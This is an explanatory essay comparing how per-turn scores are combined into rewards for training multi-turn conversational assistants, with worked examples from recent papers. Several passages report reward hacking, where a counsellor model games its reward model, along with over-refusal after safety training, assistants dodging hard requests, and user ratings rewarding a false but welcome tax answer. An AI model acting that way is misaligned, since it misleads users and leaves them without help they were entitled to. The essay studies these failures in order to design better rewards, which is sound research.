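PURE's results concern the steps of a single solution, where one wrong step can make the answer wrong. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) supports this assumption for reasoning models of that time, whose final answers were usually wrong when their first step pointed to a wrong answer.

Even in mathematics, a wrong step doesn't always ruin the answer. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one in which every step was right and one in which the model made a mistake and corrected it. They then used three process reward models to classify the solutions as correct or incorrect.

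| Process reward model | Accuracy, no errors | Accuracy, corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Yang and colleagues trained a better process reward model by labelling a step as correct if it fixes an earlier mistake or starts a sound new approach. Under a strict minimum, though, better scores for the later steps wouldn't change the score of the whole solution, because the original mistake still sets it.

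A conversation is most like a proof when the user needs every answer, as with the tax form. In a proof, the early steps may have led the model into its mistake, so it's reasonable for them to share the penalty. PURE's penalty for earlier turns makes little sense when the questions are unrelated. A correct train time doesn't cause a bad restaurant tip, but PURE's returns would penalise both equally. Over many conversations these undeserved penalties should roughly cancel out, because good answers about trains also appear in conversations without a bad reply, but the model would need more conversations to learn the same thing.

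### Remembering the worst turn so far

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the total reward is a sum, so what a model should do next depends on the current situation and not on the rewards it has already collected. If the total is a minimum instead, the best next step can also depend on those earlier rewards. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a two-step example.

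The first step gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent (the system making the choices) has no control over which. In the second step, the agent can take a safe action that gives 0, or a gamble that gives 1 with 90% probability and −2 with 10%. The aim is to make the lower of the two rewards as high as possible on average.

If the first step gave a reward of 1, the agent should gamble, because the gamble gives an expected minimum of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, while the safe action would lower the minimum to 0. If the first step gave a reward of −1, the agent should take the safe action, because the minimum can no longer rise above −1 and the gamble could lower it to −2.

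An agent that remembers the first payment gets −0.15 on average. Nägele and colleagues compare this with an earlier method that has no memory, always plays safe and gets −0.5. Most of that difference comes from the earlier method's poor choice of action, since an agent that always gambles would get −0.2 without memory. Memory adds only 0.05, but no agent can reach the best result without it.

Their solution is to store the lowest reward so far, $h_t$, and to replace each later reward with

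$$r_t' = \min(0,\; r_t - h_t).$$

The first reward stays as it is. Each later turn that lowers the minimum gets a negative reward equal to the drop, and every other turn gets 0. For Conversation A, the new rewards are 4, −1, −6, 0 and 0, which add up to −3, the minimum. Any standard method can therefore maximise the minimum by maximising the sum of the new rewards. Nägele and colleagues used the same approach to train a simulated spacecraft to land without ever going too fast. Their agent found better compromises between a good landing and a low top speed than one penalised for its speed at every moment.

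A language model's context includes its earlier replies in the conversation, which gives it some of the memory it needs. The context doesn't include their scores, so the model may fail to detect that one of them was bad. If it treated a bad reply as a good one, it would take the wrong kind of risk.

Storing the lowest reward also corrects a problem with PURE, which can give a worse reply a higher return when scores are positive. Suppose a conversation has scored 9 and 7 so far, which become rewards of 4 and 2 after subtracting 5. If the last reply scores 6, its reward of 1 is the new minimum, so PURE gives it a return of 1. If the last reply scores 9 instead, the 7 is still the worst turn, and PURE gives the reply a return of 0 because it comes after that turn. With the stored minimum, the 6 gets −1 and the 9 gets 0, so the better reply has the higher return.

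In PURE's training, wrong steps usually had negative rewards, so the problem mainly affected solutions that were already good. It would matter more for a judge that scores every reply from 1 to 10. A developer could avoid it by subtracting 10 from every score, so that no reward is above 0.

### When an early failure is useful

In some tasks, a bad turn is a normal part of getting to a good result. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) trained a model to write fast programs for graphics processors and improve them over several turns. After each turn, the model saw whether its program worked and how fast it ran. A program that didn't work scored 0, and a working one scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard version.

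Baronio and colleagues first considered rewarding each turn by its own score, but this gave no credit to a weak early program that led to a fast one later. Giving every turn the best score in the whole attempt ignored what each turn had contributed. They then compared two returns between these extremes: the discounted sum of the current and later scores, and the highest of those scores after discounting.

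Suppose the first program fails, the second works at half the standard speed, and the third runs 20% faster than the standard version. The scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.5. With a discounted sum and $\gamma = 0.4$, the failed program has a return of

$$0 + 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.4^2 \times 1.5 = 0.56.$$

With the maximum and $\gamma = 0.8$, its return is 0.96, which comes entirely from the third program. Under PURE's minimum, all three programs would get 0, so the model would not be rewarded for turning the failed program into a working one.

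The sum with $\gamma = 0.4$ gave the best results when the model had eight turns, although its first attempts were worse. The maximum with $\gamma = 0.8$ did better with fewer turns. The final model, which used the sum, produced a working program for 82% of the test tasks, up from 56% before training. A version trained only on single turns also reached 82%, but its programs were slower on average (0.85 times the standard speed, compared with 1.10 for the final model).

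Baronio and colleagues didn't test a minimum, which would have made little sense for their task because the user only needs the best program and can discard the rest. Their success also shows that PURE's results aren't evidence against every sum. A discount of 0.4 makes the next turn count for less than half as much as the current one, so later successes can't easily offset a failure. In Conversation A, this discount is enough to give the bad reply a negative return. *UserRL* (2025) tries a discounted sum for assistants that talk with users.

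### No reason to recover

The main defect of a strict minimum is that an assistant gains nothing by recovering from a bad reply. It may still give good replies after a mistake, because it learns to answer well in conversations without one. But a strict minimum never rewards skills that are useful only after a mistake, such as noticing the error, admitting it and working out which later answers it affected, even if users would have forgiven the error.

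Learning could also be slow at the start, when an assistant makes many mistakes. If most practice conversations contain a very bad reply in the first few turns, the assistant learns almost nothing from the later turns. Nägele and colleagues saw a similar problem when they rewarded only the best result in a long series of steps. The agent got zero reward for almost the whole series and was slow to start learning.

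Subtracting a baseline can make this worse. The minimum returns for Conversation A average −1.8. If a developer subtracts that average from every turn's return, the two replies after the mistake each get +1.8. This makes the model more likely to repeat them, but they would also get +1.8 if they had each scored 3 instead of 8 and 9.

### What a soft minimum restores

A soft minimum gives every turn some weight, so later replies can affect the total again. The size of their effect depends on the temperature. The table shows the soft minimum for the repaired and unrepaired conversations from earlier.

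| Rule | Recovers: 8, 2, 8, 9 | Doesn't recover: 8, 2, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict minimum | 2 | 2 |
| Soft minimum, $\tau = 1$ | 2.04 | 2.16 |
| Soft minimum, $\tau = 2$ | 2.72 | 2.34 |
| Soft minimum, $\tau = 5$ | 4.89 | 2.84 |
| Mean | 6.75 | 3.75 |

The assistant gains about two points by recovering at $\tau = 5$, but does slightly better by not recovering at $\tau = 1$. This happens because the soft minimum is a weighted average in which raising a score also reduces its weight. At a low temperature, a reply worth 8 has so little weight that it hardly affects the average, while a reply worth 3 has enough weight to pull the average above 2.

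The slope of the soft minimum $S$ shows when this happens. If $v_t$ is the weight of turn $t$, then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial s_t} = v_t\left(1 + \frac{S - s_t}{\tau}\right).$$

This is negative whenever $s_t$ is greater than $S + \tau$. In the conversation with the recovery, $S$ is 2.04 at $\tau = 1$, so improving any reply that already scores above 3.04 lowers the total.

Jia and colleagues ran into the same effect when they used the mirror image of this formula to train a process reward model. They dealt with it by treating the weights as fixed when calculating each update, which raised the model's average F1 score for finding the first error from 62.5 to 64.3.

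A developer who wants a reward for conversations can get the same effect with a different soft minimum:

$$-\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e^{-s_t/\tau}\right)$$

Its slope for each turn is $v_t$, which is always positive, so a better reply never lowers the total. At $\tau = 1$, it gives 3.38 to the conversation with the recovery and 2.52 to the one without. It still penalises a single terrible reply heavily, giving Conversation A 3.60, compared with 6 for the mediocre Conversation B.

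The weighted average also works if the temperature is high enough. In these examples, it rewards recovery when $\tau$ is above about 1.5, and it still ranks B above A up to the limit of about 7.2 found earlier. A developer could choose a value in between, but would have to check it on real conversations. PURE's temperature of 0.1 is well below this range. In the nine-step example, the rewards ran from −0.70 to 0.99, so 0.1 is equivalent to about 0.6 on a ten-point scale.

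Another option is to judge each turn by the worst reply from that point on. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes PURE's value function this way, leaving out the zeros after the worst step. Taken literally, its formula gives Conversation A returns of −3, −3, −3, 3 and 4. The bad reply and the ones before it still get a penalty, but the assistant now gets a higher return for doing well afterwards. The total is no longer exactly the minimum of the conversation, because each turn is in effect treated as the start of a new conversation.

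For reasoning that includes corrections, Jia and colleagues suggest removing whatever the model has retracted and scoring the argument that remains, instead of scoring every step the model wrote. A step then counts as good if it makes an error in the remaining argument less likely. For an assistant helping with a program or a tax form, this would mean scoring the current version after each turn, so that fixing a mistake earns a reward. This would work less well if the user had already submitted the form before the assistant fixed the mistake.

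## Which reward suits a conversational assistant?

For most conversational assistants, the best reward is probably the average of the reply scores, with a separate and much larger penalty for replies that do serious harm. This strongly discourages serious harm while still rewarding the assistant for improving good replies and recovering from bad ones. Nobody seems to have directly compared assistants trained on this reward with assistants trained on the main alternatives, so the case for it rests on partial evidence and some arithmetic.

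### Averages in current training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to act as a counsellor for simulated patients. The counsellor wrote up to four replies per conversation. A reward model built on the preferences of clinical psychologists scored each reply, and the conversation's reward was the mean of those scores.

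The reward kept rising during training, but the model's score on MindEval, an outside benchmark of mental-health support, rose and then fell. Baldo and colleagues had already seen this reward hacking when they trained on single replies. There, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.39, and about 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay". Because the failure also occurs with single replies, averaging over turns can't explain it, and switching to the minimum probably wouldn't prevent it.

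Their remedy is to have a second language model look through the replies every few training steps for habits that the reward model seems to favour, and write a penalty for each. A judge then checks every reply for these faults. The reward for a conversation becomes

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \;-\; \lambda \sum_{j} \max_t h_{j,t},$$

where $r_t$ is the reward model's score for reply $t$, and $h_{j,t}$ is 1 if that reply shows fault $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. In the single-reply experiment, where $\lambda$ was 0.5, the penalties raised the late MindEval score to 3.84. In the multi-turn experiment, MindEval scores stayed high instead of declining.

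This reward averages quality but counts each fault only once per conversation. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a single occurrence in a four-reply conversation lowers the reward as much as taking two points off one reply's score, and repeats don't lower it further. That makes sense for a dangerous suggestion, but less sense for opening with "Okay", which is harmless once and annoying only when the assistant keeps doing it.

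Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CM2*, also average over turns, but they use checklists instead of a reward model. They trained an assistant to use software tools while talking with a user. For each turn, GPT-5 wrote several yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the assistant suggests a cheaper van when the payment exceeds the user's $500 target. The reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{c} w_{t,c}\, z_{t,c},$$

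where $z_{t,c}$ is 1 if the assistant meets criterion $c$ in turn $t$, and the weights $w_{t,c}$ within a turn add up to 1.

Training on this reward worked much better than further supervised training on the same conversations. On three tests of tool use, scores rose from 18.4 to 26.8 (τ²-Bench), from 26.8 to 36.5 (the multi-turn part of BFCL-V4) and from 55.3 to 68.2 (ToolSandbox). So an average of concrete checks can work well, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try any other way of combining the turns.

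### Penalising one reply without the minimum

Both projects use versions of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model makes several attempts at the same conversation and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average. In the main multi-turn versions, every reply in an attempt gets the same credit, so an attempt with four excellent replies and one terrible one can make the terrible reply more likely too. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes the same problem with clarifying questions, where a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation get equal credit.

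Developers can fix this without giving up the average. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) trains simulated users. It scores each dialogue by its mean but compares each turn separately with the average for a group of dialogues. Suppose a group consists of Conversation A (9, 8, 2, 8, 9) and Conversation B (five replies worth 6), so the group's average is 6.6. Before any rescaling, A's bad reply gets −4.6, and its other replies get between +1.4 and +2.4. These five values average +0.6, which is the difference between A's mean of 7.2 and the group's average.

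Much of the case against averaging is an objection to giving every reply the same credit. But crediting replies separately makes training more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues assigned credit to individual turns or steps, their model improved faster at first, but training collapsed earlier and more severely than with one reward per conversation. *UserRL* reports that giving each turn only its own reward often leaves too few turns with any reward to learn from.

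### Rewarding the whole conversation

A developer can score the finished conversation instead of combining turn scores. Lior Shani and colleagues extended preference learning to whole conversations in 2024. The model learns to produce a conversation $c$ with a high probability $P(c \succ c')$ of being preferred to an alternative $c'$. CollabLLM, a 2025 method, samples possible continuations to estimate $\mathbb{E}[R(c) \mid h, y]$, the expected reward of the finished conversation after the assistant gives reply $y$ to history $h$. The assistant can then earn a reward for asking a clarifying question that makes a better answer possible later.

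Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, developed a simpler method called REFUEL. The model gives two different replies, $y$ and $y'$, at the same point in a conversation and continues each version to the end with a simulated user. A reward model scores the two finished conversations as $R$ and $R'$. Training then adjusts the new model $\pi$, relative to the previous version $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so that

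$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid h)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y' \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid h)}\right) \approx R - R'.$$

The reply that led to the better conversation becomes more likely, and $\eta$ controls how much.

Gao and colleagues used REFUEL to train Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and had GPT-4 compare its conversations with those of the untrained version. The trained model's win rate averaged 56.6% over five turns, against 54.2% for the best method that trained only the last turn. It also had a higher win rate than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B on the fourth turn (57.2% against 53.0%) and the fifth (58.6% against 55.4%), but a lower one on the first three turns and on average. With 500 test conversations, each figure is uncertain by about four points, so the differences may be partly chance.

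REFUEL would work badly with a minimum reward. If one continuation recovered from an earlier bad reply and the other didn't, both conversations could have the same minimum, and the model would learn nothing from the comparison.

Scoring the whole conversation also leaves open how much the worst turn should count. How much it does count depends on the rule the reward model has learned, which developers may not know.

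Many methods reward only the outcome. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives a maths conversation a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and rewards document writing by how closely the final text matches a reference. Such a reward can improve results while making individual turns worse. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that during training on a multi-turn programming task, the reward for the whole attempt rose by 0.331 while the average reward per step fell by 0.097. Worse turns may not matter to a programmer who only receives the finished code, but they matter in a conversation because the user has to read every reply.

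Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, divide the final reward among the turns. A model trained on outcomes estimates how much each turn $k$ contributed, $q_k$, and that turn's share of the outcome reward $R$ is

$$\frac{e^{q_k/\eta}}{\sum_{j} e^{q_j/\eta}}\, R.$$

A low temperature $\eta$ gives nearly all of the outcome reward to the most decisive turn, while a high one divides it equally among all turns. In one tutoring conversation, the largest share went to an early reply that cleared up an ambiguity. Wang and colleagues found that dividing the reward this way trained models better than giving every turn the full amount. But the formula is better at finding the reply that saved a conversation than the reply that spoiled one, because the outcome runs from 0 to 1 and every turn gets 0 when a conversation fails completely.

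### Training that already uses the worst turn

No published training of a conversational assistant appears to use the minimum alone. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, come closest. They trained models that discuss images with a user, while another model played the user and adapted its harmful requests to the replies. Each reply got a combined score for safety, usefulness and faithfulness, and the reward for the conversation was

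$$R = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

With this mixture, Conversation A gets $7.2 - 5.2\lambda$ and Conversation B gets 6, so A scores higher if $\lambda$ is below about 0.23. Every good reply still adds to the reward, unlike under the pure minimum.

In a test on the smaller of their two main models, removing this reward lowered the pass rate for safety from 55.5% to 51.1% and for helpfulness from 70.2% to 65.9%. This is the best evidence that counting the worst turn can help a conversational model, but the test removed the whole combined reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the minimum. Removing the supervised training that came first had a much larger effect, lowering the safety pass rate to 24.5%.

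Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, start from a limit. Their stated aim is to make replies as helpful as possible while keeping average safety above a threshold. Because this limit applies to the average, even a model that met it could fail badly on one turn. In practice, they maximise a weighted sum instead:

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\,(0.1\, r_t^{\text{help}} + r_t^{\text{safe}})$$

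The weight $\alpha_t$ is larger for turns where the model's eight attempts vary in safety, especially if their average safety is low. On multi-turn tests, this method reduced the attack success rate by over 10% and improved harmlessness and helpfulness.

The formula gives the lowest possible weight to a turn on which all eight attempts are equally dangerous, although Zhu and colleagues argue that the weights also deal with turns on which the model is consistently unsafe. It multiplies the variance of the safety scores by a factor that grows as safety falls, and the variance is zero when all the scores are the same. The method therefore favours turns on which the model's safety varies, and these aren't always the turns on which it behaves worst.

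CM2 has a partial floor. Some checklist items are strict, and failing one ends the attempt before the next user message. How much this lowers the reward depends on whether the average includes the turns that never happened. Suppose an assistant gets 1 on the first turn of a five-turn conversation and 0.6 on the second, where it fails a strict item. Its reward is 0.8 if the average covers only the two turns it reached, and 0.32 if the three missing turns count as 0.

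A minimum can also combine different checks on the same attempt. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a common reward equal to the lower of an accuracy score and a format score. A single format error anywhere in the attempt reduces the reward to zero, even if the answer is right.

### Five designs on the same conversations

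We can compare five possible rewards on Conversations A and B, using the following settings:

- **Mean:** the plain average.
- **Minimum:** the lowest turn score.
- **Soft minimum:** the logarithmic version from the previous section with $\tau = 2$, which never penalises an improvement.
- **Floor penalty:** the average after subtracting an extra 8 points from every reply that scores below 4.
- **Failure limit:** the average, on condition that no more than 2% of the assistant's replies over many conversations score below 4.

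The last two columns show how A's reward changes if the assistant raises its bad reply from 2 to 5, or instead raises both of its 8s to 9.

| Design | A | B | A, bad reply improved | A, good replies improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.2 | 6 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Minimum | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Soft minimum | 4.92 | 6 | 7.14 | 4.99 |
| Floor penalty | 5.6 | 6 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Failure limit | 7.2, with 20% failing | 6, none failing | 7.8, none failing | 7.6, with 20% failing |

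The soft minimum and the floor penalty give almost the same reward for fixing the bad reply, about 2.2 points. But the floor penalty also gives 0.4 points for improving the good replies, as much as the mean does, while the soft minimum gives only 0.07. A developer who wants fewer disasters can therefore use the floor penalty without giving up most of the incentive to improve good replies.

The floor penalty is also less sensitive to noise and length than the minimum. Suppose every reply in Conversation B deserves a 6, but the judge's errors have a standard deviation of one point. About 2.3% of the replies will fall below 4 by mistake, which lowers the conversation's score by about 0.18 points on average, however long it is. The expected minimum is 1.2 points too low after five turns and falls further with each additional turn.

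Its main weakness is that the reward jumps when a reply reaches the floor. Raising a reply from 2 to 3 earns only 0.2 points, while raising it from 3.9 to 4 earns more than 1.6. An assistant whose worst replies are far below the floor therefore gets little guidance on how to improve them. A penalty proportional to the shortfall would fix this. If we subtract four extra points for every point below 4, A again scores 5.6, but each step towards the floor now earns the same reward.

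The failure limit applies across all of an assistant's conversations. An assistant that always produces conversations like A breaks the limit by a wide margin. But suppose only 10% of an assistant's conversations are like A, and the rest are flawless, scoring 9, 8, 8, 8 and 9. Exactly 2% of its replies fail and its average is 8.28, so it beats an assistant that always produces conversations like B. This seems right for ordinary help with writing or travel, where most users would accept a rare bad reply if the others were much better.

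A developer would usually train under such a limit by adding a penalty for failures, raising it whenever the assistant exceeds the limit and lowering it when the assistant is well below. The failure limit then works as a floor penalty that adjusts automatically. A and B tie when the extra penalty is 6 points, so A scores below B at any higher penalty.

A limit on the failure rate is easier to explain than a penalty of 8 points, but harder to check. A developer needs about 150 replies with no failures to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 2%. If the judge wrongly fails 2% of good replies, those errors alone are enough to bring the measured rate to about the limit. An overall limit can also hide failures in a rare but high-risk subject. If few questions were about medicines, an assistant could fail a quarter of them and still stay within 2%, so each high-risk subject needs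 its own limit.

### Benefits and side effects of weighting the worst turn

Safety is the best-supported reason to give the worst turn more weight. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply fell from 82% to 32% for the smaller model after the full training, and from 68% to 28% for the larger one. These figures include the effects of the supervised training and the adaptive attacks, so we can't credit the drop to the reward alone.

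Scoring each reply separately isn't enough for safety, however. *TRACE* (2026) cites findings that a conversation can be unsafe even when each turn is safe on its own, because a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. The judge therefore has to read the earlier turns and lower the score of the reply that completes the harmful answer.

One bad reply can also make a user lose trust in an assistant, but no training study has shown that a worst-turn reward makes users trust an assistant more. More consistent behaviour is also only a predicted effect of this reward.

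One possible cost is blandness. Suppose an assistant can always give a cautious reply worth 7, or a bolder one that scores 9 nine times out of ten and 2 otherwise. The bold reply is better on average (8.3). With the minimum, the best choice depends on the length of the conversation:

| Reward | Always cautious | Always bold, 3 turns | Always bold, 5 turns | Always bold, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
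| Expected mean | 7 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Expected minimum | 7 | 7.10 | 6.13 | 4.44 |
| Expected floor penalty | 7 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

An assistant trained on the minimum would learn to be bold in short conversations and cautious in long ones. With the floor penalty, it would be bold at every length if bold replies fail less than about 13% of the time. No one has tested whether real assistants would become blander in this way. Averaging doesn't guarantee lively replies either. In Baldo and colleagues' single-reply experiment, scores during reward hacking fell most on the part of MindEval that measures whether replies sound natural and not formulaic.

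The evidence for needless refusals is better, though it doesn't come from minimum rewards. *TRACE* reports that safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests. A worst-turn reward could increase these refusals if the judge treats a refusal as acceptable and an attempted answer as a possible disaster. Hu and colleagues' model became more helpful as well as safer, but their test conversations turn risky after a safe opening, and the judge had instructions not to mark down a correct refusal as unhelpful. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the model refuses ordinary requests.

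Their scoring guide includes a good precaution against curt refusals. On a safety scale from −3 to 3, a bare refusal gets 0, a refusal with a lecture gets 2, and only a firm, neutral and concise reply gets 3. If developers train on scores like these, a curt refusal can become the lowest-scoring turn in a conversation, which gives the assistant an incentive to explain itself or offer something safer.

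Avoiding hard requests is a similar risk. If a failed attempt at a difficult proof scores 2 and "I can't solve this" scores 5, an assistant trained on the minimum score may stop trying. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) suggests a way to prevent this. It mixes solvable problems with ones where the user never supplies necessary information, and the model should abstain only on the second kind. A conversational reward could likewise score "I can't" low when the assistant had everything it needed.

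The minimum may also encourage the assistant to end conversations early, as we saw. *WeaSuL* (2021) warns of a roughly similar problem in older dialogue systems, where a common reward that subtracts a small constant for every turn may lead the system to end conversations prematurely. Nobody has measured this effect for a minimum reward. It shouldn't happen in training where the user's messages are fixed in advance, as in CM2, but it could when a simulated user decides whether to continue.

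### A floor for serious failures only

A low score doesn't tell us whether a reply was dangerous or merely clumsy, so it makes sense to judge the two separately. If $h_t$ is a score for helpfulness and style, and $g_t$ is 1 for a reply that does serious harm and 0 for any other, the reward could be

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(h_t - c\, g_t\right).$$

If the reply that scored 2 in Conversation A is a clumsy summary, the reward stays at the mean of 7.2. If that reply recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the reward with $c = 20$ falls to 3.2. Good replies in the other four turns still raise the reward, but they can't easily make up for the dangerous one.

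Hu and colleagues use this division to select conversations for supervised training, keeping a conversation only if its *lowest* safety score and its *average* helpfulness score both reach their thresholds. This split is probably right for most assistants. A dull paragraph followed by three good ones is still decent help, but instructions for a crime remain available to the user however good the later replies are.

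A strict gate that gives zero reward to any conversation with a serious failure would be simpler, but training can stall if the assistant fails often. With GRPO, the model learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so if every attempt fails the gate, it can't learn that one was less dangerous than the others. It's safer to start with a graded penalty or supervised training, and tighten the rule once the assistant usually passes.

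The floor should also depend on whether the assistant can still repair the mistake. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a report on a voice assistant, describes a scorer that distinguishes between requirements the assistant has met, violations it can't undo and obligations still pending. The scorer never rewards the assistant for claiming to have finished a task before it has. A travel assistant that booked the wrong flight without permission would fail even if it apologised. Suggesting the wrong flight would lower its score much less if it corrected the mistake before the user paid.

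Developers can't list every serious failure in advance. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on about 15,000 pairs that targeted the faults they had found, the new model was also hacked, mostly through different faults. A list of severe failures will likewise need regular additions, so someone will have to keep reading conversations to find new failures.

### Should training copy users' ratings?

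Even a perfect formula for predicting users' ratings might be the wrong reward, because users can't mark down errors they don't notice and may mark down correct answers they didn't want to hear. No study seems to have measured how often users give high ratings to conversations that contained a harmful reply. Researchers could measure this by showing users the errors afterwards and asking them to rate the conversation again.

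*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of unwelcome answers. A language model plays the user and updates two numbers after every reply, one for how upset the user is and one for the user's relationship with the assistant. The final numbers determine the reward. In "defence" scenes, the user pressures the assistant, which has to keep a necessary boundary. The assistant succeeds in these scenes if the user ends up calmer and still willing to talk, even if not fully satisfied.

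For example, suppose the user's anger starts at 75 out of 100 and a realistic good outcome is 30. An assistant that lowers it to 30 gets full marks for that part of the reward, and gains nothing more by giving in to lower it to 0. The 15 models that Zhu and colleagues tested supported users and built rapport well but struggled to keep boundaries. Training on the simulated user's reactions raised Qwen3-8B's overall score from −22.4 to +22.4.

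Rewarding a turn when the user becomes less upset or friendlier can still penalise a correct response. A firm refusal that raises anger by 10 points and harms the relationship by 10 gets −0.1, even if it was right. Zhu and colleagues also reward the final state, which should limit the damage because the user may calm down later. However, their users are simulated, and real people may stay angry for longer.

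Outcomes are an alternative to ratings. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes training on results such as a completed task, a resolved issue or a purchase. Knowing whether the assistant fixed a customer's internet connection is more informative than knowing whether the customer liked every message. But a purchase is mainly what the company wants, and an assistant rewarded for sales may learn to pressure people. Many conversations, such as those giving advice about a career or a divorce, have no clear outcome to measure.

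User ratings are most useful for questions that users can judge best, such as whether an explanation was clear, whether the tone was irritating and whether they had to repeat themselves. Doctors can better judge whether a dose was safe, and tests can check whether a program works. A sensible reward would therefore use user ratings to score helpfulness and style, and expert judgements or automated checks to penalise serious failures. A reward based on expert preferences can still be hacked, as happened in the counselling experiments, where the reward model came from psychologists' judgements, but experts can recognise harm that a user would miss.

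The choice of ratings matters even more with a worst-turn reward. Suppose a user rates an assistant's five replies 9, 8, 2, 8 and 9, giving the 2 to a reply that correctly said an expense wasn't tax-deductible. If that reply had wrongly said the expense was deductible, the user would have given it a 9. The false answer would raise the reward by 1.4 points if the reward is the mean rating, and by 6 points if it is the minimum.
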